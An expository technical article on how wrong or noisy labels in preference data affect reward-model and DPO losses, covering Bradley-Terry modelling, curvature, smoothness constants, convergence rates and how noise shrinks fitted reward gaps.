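# Label noise in preference-learning losses and its effect on curvature, smoothness and convergence

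## Preference pairs, reward models and the meaning of a smooth loss

Label noise in preference learning is the presence of wrong or arbitrary labels among the comparisons that developers use to train language models on human judgement. It arises when a labeller makes a mistake or has no basis for choosing, and nothing in the data shows which labels are affected. Each comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response a person (or, often now, another language model) judged better. A training procedure uses many such pairs to fit either a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, or the language model itself. In both cases the procedure minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels.

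Wrong labels can move the minimum of the loss and so change what the model learns. They can also change the shape of the loss on the way to the minimum, which governs how fast training proceeds. Optimisation theory has exact terms for that shape, including "smooth", but people use this word loosely enough to cause confusion.

### From a comparison to a loss

The standard account of how a pair gets its label is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that served at first to rank sports teams. Each response has a latent strength, and the chance that a judge picks response 1 over response 2 is the first strength divided by the sum of the two. Write each strength as the exponential of a reward r, divide top and bottom by exp(r₁), and the formula becomes

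P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the rewards, the reward gap, appears in the result. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draws out the corollary that adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability at all. That harmless-looking fact matters later for the curvature.

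*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) offers one explanation for the randomness in preference labels. Suppose every response has a fixed true value, and each annotator perceives that value with a private bias and picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A Gaussian distribution gives the similar Thurstone model of 1927. Multiplying the biases by a factor makes the choice probability the sigmoid of the true gap divided by that factor. This factor is the labeller temperature, and raising it moves every choice probability closer to one half. Doubling both the temperature and every true gap leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot separate the temperature from the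 scale of the true gaps.

A label can favour the lower-reward response without being a mistake. At a true reward gap of 1 and a labeller temperature of 1, 27% of error-free labels do. Errors, which reverse the label the labeller would otherwise have given, add to this share.

Training runs the model backwards. The developer has the labels and wants the rewards, so the developer looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, or equivalently the ones that minimise the average negative logarithm of their probability. Let ĝ be the fitted gap, meaning the model's reward for the chosen response minus its reward for the rejected one. Each pair then contributes

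loss = −log σ(u) = log(1 + exp(−u)), with u = ĝ/τ

This is the logistic loss. The divisor τ is the loss temperature, which is 1 in an ordinary reward model, and u is the scaled gap. When the model scores both responses equally (u = 0), the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 at u = 2 and rises to 2.13 at u = −2, where the model's ranking contradicts the label.

The slope of the loss is −σ(−u), which ranges from nearly −1 when the model's ordering strongly contradicts the label to nearly 0 when it strongly agrees. A wrong label on a pair that the model already orders correctly therefore gets close to full weight in the next update. At u = −2 the weight is 0.88, compared with 0.12 for a correct label on a pair with the same size of gap.

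In practice the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, so training often stops before it reaches the minimum of the loss.

A preference dataset also typically compares each response with only one other, once. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest that ranked 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. Reliably estimating a separate score for each of N responses takes on the order of N log N comparisons, and a preference dataset has about N/2. Reward models can still work with so few because they predict rewards from features that many responses share. But each pair typically has only one label, so if that label is wrong, there are no others for the same pair to correct it.

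### The same loss without a reward model

Once developers have a reward model, they usually use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to maximize the reward its responses receive, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model it started as. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model, and the derivation takes three lines.

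Treat the language model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty has the form

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and is too expensive to compute in practice. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Since Z depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Put the remaining gap into the logistic loss, with y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one:

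loss = −log σ(βĝ), with ĝ = log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) )

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The implicit reward of a response is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. If the fitted gap is the difference of these log-ratios without β, then β takes the place of 1/τ, so a small β means a high loss temperature. Rafailov and colleagues include β in the reward instead, which changes only the notation. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* reproduces the original code, which multiplies by β just before applying the sigmoid.

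With a smaller β, the policy must depart further from the reference model to predict the same preference. At β = 0.1 the loss temperature is 10, so a predicted preference of 73% needs a fitted gap of 10. The policy must therefore raise the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the reference model. Small changes per token can produce this factor because log-probabilities add up over the hundreds of tokens in a response. At β = 1, a factor of 2.7 is enough. Wrong labels affect DPO in the same way as they affect the logistic loss. Lambert lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the many models trained with DPO.

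### Slope, curvature and step size

Optimisers find a minimum by following the slope downhill. The gradient of a loss is the vector of its first derivatives, one per parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. For the one-variable quadratic f(x) = ½ax², with a positive, the gradient is ax and the Hessian is a.

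Gradient descent repeats one move: subtract from the parameters the gradient times a step size γ, which machine-learning practitioners call the learning rate. On the quadratic this gives

x_new = x − γax = (1 − γa)x

so each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by the same factor. The distance shrinks if 1 − γa lies between −1 and 1, which means γ below 2/a. Take f(x) = x², where a = 2 and the limit is therefore 1. From x = 1, a step size of 0.5 lands on the minimum at once. A step size of exactly 1 jumps between 1 and −1 for ever. At 1.1 the sequence runs −1.2, 1.44, −1.73, and after twenty steps x is beyond 38. Each step overshoots the minimum by more than the distance it started from.

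The smoothness constant L extends this limit to general functions. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, define a function as L-smooth if moving the parameters by some distance never changes the gradient by more than L times that distance. For a function with second derivatives, this means that no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds L in absolute value anywhere. On the quadratic, L = a. They prove that one step of gradient descent with step size γ lowers an L-smooth function by at least γ(1 − γL/2) times the squared length of the gradient, which is positive only for γ below 2/L, so the bound does not guarantee a decrease for larger steps. Gradient descent does diverge on the quadratic when γ exceeds 2/L, because the curvature is the same everywhere, but on a loss whose curvature varies, such as the logistic loss, a larger step may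 still work in regions where the curvature is smaller.

Smoothness bounds the curvature from above, while strong convexity bounds it from below. A function is μ-strongly convex, for μ > 0, if at every point it lies above its tangent by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. If the function is twice differentiable, this means that every eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least μ. The quadratic has μ = a.

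The condition number is the ratio L/μ, and for a quadratic in one variable it is always 1. Gradient descent can become slow when two quadratics with different curvatures share a step size. In f(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²), the curvatures are 100 and 1, and γ must be below 0.02 for x to converge. At γ = 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y keeps 99% of its value at each step and takes about 690 steps to shrink a thousandfold. If the larger curvature is 10,000 and γ is reduced to 0.0001 to match, y takes about 69,000 steps. Garrigos and Gower prove the general result that the number of steps grows in proportion to L/μ.

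A smaller smoothness constant therefore does not speed up convergence by itself. Dividing the whole function by ten reduces both curvatures to a tenth and makes the safe step size ten times larger, so the number of steps stays the same. If the developer does not change the step size, progress in the slow direction becomes ten times slower.

### When strong convexity fails

The loss used to train a reward model is not strongly convex in the rewards, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves it unchanged. Its curvature in that direction is therefore zero. For example, f(r₁, r₂) = ½(r₁ − r₂ − 1)² is minimized whenever r₁ − r₂ = 1. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so L/μ is infinite. Gradient descent still solves the problem quickly because it never moves in the flat direction.

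The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality covers such cases. It requires, for some positive μ and at every point,

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f_min)

where ∇f is the gradient and f_min the lowest value of the function. In words, wherever the loss is well above its minimum, the slope must be steep. On ½ax² the left side is ½a²x² and the right side is μ·½ax², so the inequality holds with μ = a. The toy reward problem satisfies it with μ = 2. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, showed in a few lines that the inequality, together with smoothness, makes each step of size 1/L cut the remaining excess loss by at least the fraction μ/L. The function need not even be convex. One of their examples, x² + 3 sin²x, has a wavy profile and still satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32.

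The logistic loss on a single label does not satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. As u grows, the loss falls roughly like exp(−u), but half the squared slope falls like ½exp(−2u), so the ratio of the second to the first approaches zero. The ratio is 0.18 at u = 0, 0.003 at u = 5 and 0.00002 at u = 10. It also approaches zero as u becomes more negative, though more slowly, because the slope never exceeds 1 in size while the loss keeps growing. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt note that logistic regression satisfies the inequality on any bounded region, but the constant can be very small when the region is large.

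Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) look back on their own paper in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*. They recall an objection from the optimisation researcher Francis Bach that the constant in the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality may be so small that, over any realistic number of steps, the promised fast rate is slower than the rate convexity alone gives. They also concede that no standard neural network satisfies the inequality everywhere, although versions restricted to a region of parameter space may hold.

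### Smooth, flat and soft

"The loss is smoother" can mean three different things. One is that the smoothness constant is small. This constant measures the sharpest curvature anywhere on the loss surface and determines the safe step size.

Another meaning of "smooth" is that the curvature is low at the minimum, which is often called a "flat minimum". This describes the loss only near that point, so a loss can have a flat minimum without having a finite smoothness constant. The function x⁴ is an example, because its curvature of 12x² is zero at the minimum but grows without limit away from it. This kind of flatness also slows gradient descent. Half the squared slope of x⁴ is 8x² times the function itself, so the best available PL constant shrinks to zero as x approaches the minimum, and so does the convergence rate.

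Soft labels are a property of the data and are distinct from a smooth loss. A hard label records that response 1 won, while a soft label gives it, for example, a 0.8 probability of winning. Making labels softer is commonly called "label smoothing", but the name does not imply lower curvature. Hard labels dominate in practice. According to Lambert, developers who collect graded ratings mostly reduce them to chosen and rejected. Meta's Llama 2 kept the strength of preference as a margin, which it subtracted from the fitted gap inside the sigmoid. Llama 3 dropped the margin after the gains faded at scale. A margin is not a soft label, because it moves the point at which the loss becomes small.

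### What wrong labels might change

If some of the recorded labels, fewer than half, are reversed, the loss may become easier or harder to minimise. Which happens depends on the step size and on how the reversed labels affect the smoothness constant L, the curvature near the minimum, and the ratio between them.

Whether training on noisy labels still converges to the right reward model depends on what the model has to get right. Sun and colleagues argue that it only needs to put responses in the correct order, since its purpose is to identify the better one, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that equally well. By this standard, noise that shrinks every reward gap without reversing any is harmless. The argument is convincing for a developer who samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It is weaker when a policy is trained to maximize reward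 with a KL penalty, because halving every reward gap then has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling the penalty weight β. In DPO, the reward gap is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so fitting a gap of the wrong size directly changes the language model.

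## How wrong labels enter the expected divergence over response pairs

A labeller can misread a clear-cut pair, choose almost at random between two close responses, or have different preferences from other labellers. In each case the recorded label contradicts the reward the developer is trying to recover, but the three kinds of noise distort the fitted rewards differently.

### Three sources of noise

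The simplest noise model is the uniform random flip, in which each recorded label has the same probability ε of being the opposite of the labeller's judgement. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) use this model in *Provably Robust DPO*. They assume that ε is below one half and that the developer knows it, although in practice they choose it by cross-validation. Misclicks and swapped columns produce noise of roughly this kind.

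An annotator may also make most errors in one direction. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, give the example of someone who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. They argue that randomly swapping the order of the two responses turns two unequal flip rates into a single one. In their synthetic example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs. Labels on those pairs are never wrong and labels on the rest are wrong half the time, so the single rate is 10%. But that rate is an average. In the GPT-4 example, labels are still wrong only on pairs where GPT-3's response was better, so a reward model that can recognise GPT-4's style can learn the bias along with the preferences.

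Other labels are wrong because the two responses have similar rewards. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model this separately from flips. In their model, a label is correct with probability σ(g/T), where g is the true reward gap and T is the labeller temperature. At T = 1, 1.8% of labels are wrong when the gap is 4, and 38% are wrong when it is 0.5. Doubling T reduces a pair's rate of correct labels from 90% to 75%.

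The noise rate depends on the gap between the two responses' rewards as well as on the temperature T. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model as the truth and raised T until 20% of simulated labels contradicted it, which required T = 0.9 on a summarisation dataset and T = 0.53 on a dialogue dataset. They also simulated a labeller that adds a Gaussian error to each reward before comparing, as an imperfect reward model would. This labeller also makes most of its errors on pairs with similar rewards.

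Stable disagreement between annotators reflects different preferences rather than error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples they read, response length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while mistakes or broken output in a response played a part in only 14% and 24%. Over 75% involved matters such as style or an underspecified prompt. Someone who likes short answers will probably continue to like them, so collecting more labels does not average this disagreement away.

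Real labels presumably mix all of these. The simulated labeller in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) draws a choice from the scaled true gap and then flips it with a fixed probability. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two stages but makes the flip rate depend on features of each pair, such as response length, on the grounds that long responses take more effort to judge and so make errors more likely.

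### How many labels are wrong

Nobody can observe the true reward behind a human label, so every estimate of label noise compares the labels with something else, such as a second labeller's choices or a fitted model's predictions. Which labels count as noise depends on that comparison.

Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) tried to separate mistakes from shared preferences in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*. They asked ten experts to judge the same 200 pairs of crystals by their electronic band structure, and compared the choices with a numerical score. If two experts had both followed the score with independent error rates e₁ and e₂, they would have disagreed on a share e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) of the crystal pairs. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than that, which suggests that they shared a criterion the score lacked. In the larger training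 set, 21% of votes contradicted the score but the fitted flip rate was only about 5%, so treating the score as the truth would have overestimated the flip rate about fourfold.

For language-model responses, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest. Ten people repeated 75 judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% on pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Labeller temperature would produce this pattern, though with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. Suppose a person picks the response they usually like less with probability m, independently each time. Two sessions then disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), and a disagreement of 32% gives m = 20%. If m varies because some pairs are closer than others,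 its average is above 20%.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) compares a language model's labels with human labels on 155,577 pairs from Chatbot Arena and finds that they agree on 68%. By the same arithmetic, if the two sets of labels have independent errors at equal rates, each is wrong on about 20% of pairs. If one set is entirely correct, the other is wrong on 32%.

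Rates this high can occur even when no labels are flipped. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation that drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels that the true rewards alone would give.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns low probability, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. The two highest figures probably overestimate the error rate. The count of 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF is about twice its number of pairs, which suggests that the classifier scored each response alone. If so, it could flag a correct label because the preferred response, though better than the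 other, was still poor.

Some inconsistency comes from people who have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which an annotator gave different scores to the same response to the same prompt in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models. One annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" The paper attributes only one case (2%) to a genuine preference that had changed.

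Older figures fall in a similar range. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of a sample of 300 pairs, while language models agreed with one another on more than 90%. The models may share the same biases, so their higher agreement does not mean they label better. Im and Li cite estimates of more than 25% noise in HH-RLHF, and Gao and colleagues collect estimates of 19% to 37% for human labels on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots.

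Disagreement of 20% to 40% is therefore common, but it is not an estimate of ε. Most of it could come from close choices and differences in taste, so the share of labels recorded the wrong way round may be much smaller.

### The noisy preference probability

Let p* be the probability that the labeller favours the first response before any flip. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, p* = σ(g/T). The recorded label favours the first response if the labeller favoured it and no flip occurred, or if the labeller favoured the second response and a flip did occur. Adding the two probabilities gives

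p̃ = (1 − ε)p* + ε(1 − p*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p*

Chowdhury and colleagues use this formula with one flip rate for the whole dataset, and Xu and colleagues with a separate rate for each pair. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what flips do:

p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p* − ½)

Label flips shrink every probability's distance from one half by the same factor, and all the resulting probabilities lie between ε and 1 − ε. With a flip rate of 10%, at most 90% of the labels favour the preferred response, even in the most one-sided comparison.

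Disagreement between labellers affects p*, which for a randomly chosen labeller is the average over all possible labellers. For example, if 70% of labellers see a gap of 4 on a pair and the other 30% see a gap of −4, with T = 1 and no flips, the average is 0.7 × 0.982 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.693. Labellers who all see a gap of 4, but whose labels flip 30% of the time, produce the same 0.693. Although nobody made a mistake in the first case, the expected loss on this pair is the same in both.

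Developers who have several labels per pair often keep only the majority vote, which changes the probability again. If three labellers each favour the first response with probability 0.693, the majority favours it with probability 0.77. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority votes and on all the individual labels. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the majority-vote model gave the chosen response an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on individual labels. Majority voting therefore moves the model's probabilities further from 50%, whether the minority was careless or had different tastes.

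### Cross-entropy and its floor

It helps now to fix the order of the two responses, so that the scaled gap u compares the first response with the second, whichever one the label favours. The model's probability for the first response is q = σ(u). The KL divergence between the noisy preference probability and the model's is

KL(p̃ ‖ q) = p̃ log(p̃/q) + (1 − p̃) log((1 − p̃)/(1 − q))

Splitting each logarithm into two gives

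KL(p̃ ‖ q) = [−p̃ log q − (1 − p̃) log(1 − q)] − [−p̃ log p̃ − (1 − p̃) log(1 − p̃)]

The first bracket is the cross-entropy, the logistic loss averaged over the labels the pair might receive. The second is the label entropy, which measures how unpredictable the label is. The expected divergence over pairs is therefore the expected cross-entropy minus the expected label entropy.

The label entropy does not depend on the model's parameters, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p̃, so the expected cross-entropy cannot fall below the label entropy.

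For a true gap of 4 with both temperatures at 1, the label entropy is 0.09 without flips. A flip rate of 10% raises it to 0.36. If the loss on fresh data levels off at 0.36, the model may therefore have nothing left to learn from such pairs. The loss on the training pairs can go lower, because a large model can memorise their labels.

The KL divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for a label that does occur approaches zero, so Sun and colleagues cap the log-ratio at a constant. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the capped divergence of a neural reward model goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows, provided training gets close enough to the lowest loss. Their target is the probability that generated the labels, so if that probability includes flips, the same argument shows convergence to p̃ rather than p*.

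### Noise as a linear term

Since q = σ(u), log q = −log(1 + e^(−u)) and log(1 − q) = −u − log(1 + e^(−u)). Substituting both into the cross-entropy gives

loss(u) = p̃ log(1 + e^(−u)) + (1 − p̃)(u + log(1 + e^(−u))) = log(1 + e^(−u)) + (1 − p̃)u

The first term is the loss for a pair whose labels always favour the first response. Only the second term depends on the noise. It is linear in the scaled gap, and its slope is the probability that a label favours the second response. The more often labels contradict the model's ordering, the higher the loss for a large gap.

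Without flips the slope would be 1 − p*, so flips add

ε(2p* − 1)u

to the loss. If the first response is the better one, this is a charge on every unit of gap in the correct direction. It is largest for clear-cut pairs, where 2p* − 1 is near 1, and zero for pairs that labellers already split evenly. A straight line has no curvature, so flips tilt the loss and move its lowest point without changing its second derivative at any given u.

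Pan and colleagues write the expected loss equivalently as (1 − ε) times the loss on the correct label plus ε times the loss on the wrong one, where ε can vary from sample to sample. They conclude that minimising it forces a model to memorise errors, but this does not follow, because the expected loss has a single minimum for each pair and label noise only moves that minimum. A model can memorise errors when a real dataset replaces the expectation with one label, which the model can fit exactly.

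### Where the minimum moves

The slope of the per-pair loss is −σ(−u) + (1 − p̃), which equals σ(u) − p̃. It is zero when

u = log(p̃/(1 − p̃))

This is the log-odds of the recorded label. *Mind the Gap* (2026) states the clean case, in which the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the log-odds equal the true reward gap. With flips and a labeller temperature T, the minimiser becomes

u = log( ((1 − ε)e^(g/T) + ε) / (εe^(g/T) + 1 − ε) )

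If both temperatures are 1, the flip rate is 0.1 and the true gap is 4, then p* = 0.982, p̃ = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.982 = 0.886, and the fitted gap is log(0.886/0.114) = 2.05. A model with the true gap would have an expected loss of 0.48, compared with 0.36 at the fitted gap, so minimising the loss gives the wrong gap. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps.

| True gap | p* | p̃ | Fitted gap | Share of the true gap kept |
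|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.598 | 0.40 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 1.42 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.886 | 2.05 | 51% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.900 | 2.19 | 27% |

Very small gaps are multiplied by 1 − 2ε, here 0.8. Large gaps are capped at log((1 − ε)/ε), here 2.20, because no pair can have more than 90% of its labels in one direction. A loss temperature other than 1 multiplies every fitted gap by the same factor. In DPO with β = 0.1, the pair with a true gap of 4 would end at a log-ratio gap of 20.5 instead of 40.

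Wrong labels don't change the order of each pair as long as ε is below one half, because p̃ is then above one half exactly when p* is, and the fitted gap has the same sign as the true one. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports results consistent with this for reward models trained on deliberately swapped labels. Their average margin shrank steadily as more labels were swapped, but one model's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped. Preserving the order is useful because, as Nishimori and colleagues show, if a reward ranks all responses correctly, the policy that maximises it with a KL penalty has a higher true reward than the reference model.

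Getting a higher reward than the reference model is a weak requirement, though. Flips shrink a gap of 8 to about a quarter of its size and a gap of 0.5 to about four fifths. A developer could in principle undo a uniform shrinkage by lowering β, but no single value of β can correct both of these gaps.

### When rewards share features

The argument that order is preserved assumes that the model can set the gap for each pair independently. When responses share features, the model cannot do this, and uneven shrinkage of the gaps can then change the weight of one feature relative to another.

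Suppose the true reward gives 4 points for a correct answer and 1 point for each unit of conciseness, and the reward model is linear in these two features. Half the training pairs differ only in correctness, and the other half only by one unit of conciseness. With T = 1, τ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the model fits both kinds of pair exactly and learns a weight of 2.05 for correctness and 0.78 for conciseness. It therefore weights correctness 2.6 times as much as a unit of conciseness, instead of four times as much.

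Suppose that in a new pair, the first response is correct but three units less concise than the second, which is wrong. The true gap is 4 − 3 = 1, in favour of the correct response. The fitted gap is 2.05 − 3 × 0.78 = −0.28, so the model ranks the wrong response higher. The flipped labels caused this error even though the model ordered every training pair correctly.

A higher labeller temperature does not have this effect. At T = 2 without flips, the fitted weights are 2 and 0.5, half their true size but in the same ratio, and the new pair gets a gap of 0.5 in the right direction. The two kinds of noise can differ in this respect even when they produce the same share of contradictory labels.

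The effect of flipped labels on the direction of the fitted weight vector depends on the features of the training pairs. If the feature differences between responses follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, flips do not change the direction. The average feature difference among pairs with a given true gap then lies along the same line for every gap, so flips change only the vector's length. Real preference data may not have this symmetry, and a dataset with a few decisive features and many minor ones is closer to the example above.

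### What the labels can identify

To reverse the shrinkage, a developer would need to know the flip rate and the labeller temperature. Comparisons determine the temperature only relative to the scale of the rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes that scale for a reward that is a weighted sum of component rewards by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. If the fitted ratios of weight to temperature are 2 and 6, their sum of 8 gives a temperature of 1/8 and weights of 0.25 and 0.75. This convention about units makes labellers comparable, but it does not measure how strongly anyone cares about the outcome.

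The flip rate is harder to pin down, because on close pairs it looks like temperature. For small gaps,

p̃ ≈ ½ + (1 − 2ε)g/(4T)

so only the ratio (1 − 2ε)/T matters. A labeller with a flip rate of 0.1 and a temperature of 1 is nearly indistinguishable there from one who never flips and has a temperature of 1.25. At a true gap of 0.5, the first produces a noisy preference probability of 0.598 and the second 0.599. Telling them apart would take nearly two million labels, even for someone who knew the gap exactly. At a gap of 4 the probabilities are 0.886 and 0.961, and about 70 labels are enough.

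The flip rate is therefore visible only on pairs with large gaps, where temperature produces almost no contradictory labels. Researchers need to identify these pairs without relying on the same labels, for instance by planting comparisons with an obvious answer. The flip rate on those comparisons may not apply to ordinary ones if, as Xu and colleagues assume, labellers make more mistakes on long and difficult responses.

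Even a perfect estimate of p̃ on every pair cannot distinguish a noise rate of ε from a rate of 1 − ε with every underlying preference reversed, because both give the same p̃. For example, 10% label noise under one reward looks the same as 90% noise under the opposite reward. Assuming that ε is below one half removes this ambiguity, but the assumption can fail. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) finds that human labels contradicted the benchmark's own reward in 60% and 55% of pairs in two datasets for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. The analysis treats these contradictions as noise, but people may have judged the movements by a standard that the benchmark's reward leaves out. Counting contradictions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

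Separating flips from stable disagreement requires several labels for the same pair and a record of who gave each one. Okabe and colleagues could argue for a shared criterion because all ten experts judged the same 200 pairs. With only one label per pair, a labeller's mistake looks the same as a minority view.

### Which pairs the data contain

The expected divergence is an average over pairs, so how a developer collects pairs determines how much each one counts. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that in DPO the pairs typically come from the reference model, but the best policy, which DPO aims to find, may favour responses the reference model rarely produces. Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a single model and grouped them into four pairs. Responses from one model tend to resemble each other, which makes the gaps between them small and labeller temperature a large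 source of noise.

Others select pairs that differ more. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* ranked 100 candidate pairs for each participant and kept the 15 that differed most. Its reward model then used only the 291 pairs with a "much better" judgement. This makes the labels more consistent but removes close pairs from the loss.

These weights have no effect on the minimum if the labels contain no flips, the model can represent the true reward, and the comparisons link all the responses. Every pair's divergence is then lowest at the same rewards. With flips, this is no longer true, even if the model has a separate reward for each response.

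Suppose four responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 4, 0, 3 and 1.5, both temperatures are 1, and the flip rate is 0.1. The data consist almost entirely of the comparisons A with B, C with D, and D with B, in equal numbers. Flips shrink the gap between A and B from 4 to 2.05. They shrink the other two gaps from 1.5 to 1.12 each, which puts C above B by 2.24. The model therefore ranks C above A by 0.19, although A is better by 1. Nishimori and colleagues assume for their ranking results that every possible pair has some chance of appearing, but here a very small chance of comparing A with C would not restore the order. If that comparison appears as often as each of the other three, the minimum puts A above C by 0.61. Without flips, both datasets would give the true gap of 1.

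## Does label noise make the loss smoother?

Wrong labels pull every preference probability towards one half, so a model trained on them has a less extreme target. For the logistic loss, flipped labels reduce the average slope at the start of training, leave the largest curvature unchanged and usually increase the curvature at the minimum. These are separate properties, so a less extreme target does not by itself imply a smoother loss or permit larger training steps. Noise does reduce the smoothness constant of some other losses. The calculations below set the loss temperature to 1, so the scaled gap u equals the fitted gap.

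### Differentiating the loss twice

The expected loss on one pair has the slope σ(u) − p̃, and differentiating once more gives its curvature:

loss″(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u))

The noisy preference probability p̃ affects the slope of the loss but not its curvature, which is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). The curvature peaks at 1/4, where u = 0, and falls to 0.105 at u = ±2 and 0.018 at u = ±4. The smoothness constant L is therefore 1/4 whether the labels are perfect, 30% flipped or random. In every case, gradient descent is certain to lower the loss if the step size is below 2/L = 8.

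Label noise does make the slope less steep. Take a pair on which every error-free label favours the first response. At u = 0, the slope is −0.5 without flips and −0.4 with a flip rate of 10%. The drop in loss from u = 0 to the lowest point also shrinks, from 0.69 to 0.37. People may have these changes in mind when they call the noisy loss smoother, but neither affects the safe step size.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, prove the corresponding result for DPO. They study log-linear policies, in which the fitted gap is a linear function of the parameters, up to a constant from the reference model. Let v be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses. At β = 1, one pair contributes the Hessian

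σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) vvᵀ

Swapping the label turns v into −v and u into −u, which leaves the Hessian unchanged. Its largest eigenvalue is at most ‖v‖²/4 for both clean and flipped labels. The gradient, however, shifts by exactly v, whatever the parameters are. The eigenvalue bound holds for any choice of flips, including random ones and the worst an attacker could pick to steer the model.

The same proof gives a lower bound on curvature that also doesn't depend on the labels. Over any fixed range of fitted gaps, the smallest value of σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) depends only on the range. For example, between −4 and 4 the curvature ranges from 0.018 to 0.25, a ratio of 14, whatever the flip rate. Label flips can change the conditioning of the problem only by changing which gaps the model produces.

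Label noise can do harm even when the clean and corrupted losses have the same smoothness constant, as Yang and colleagues show with a deliberately trivial example. Suppose the clean loss is constant, so its curvature is zero everywhere, and corruption adds a fixed vector to the gradient. Clean training leaves the parameters where they started, while corrupted training moves them the same distance at every step and never stops. To bound the damage over a run of any length, they also need positive curvature. One way to get it is to add a quadratic penalty on the distance from the reference parameters, which raises the curvature by the same amount at every point.

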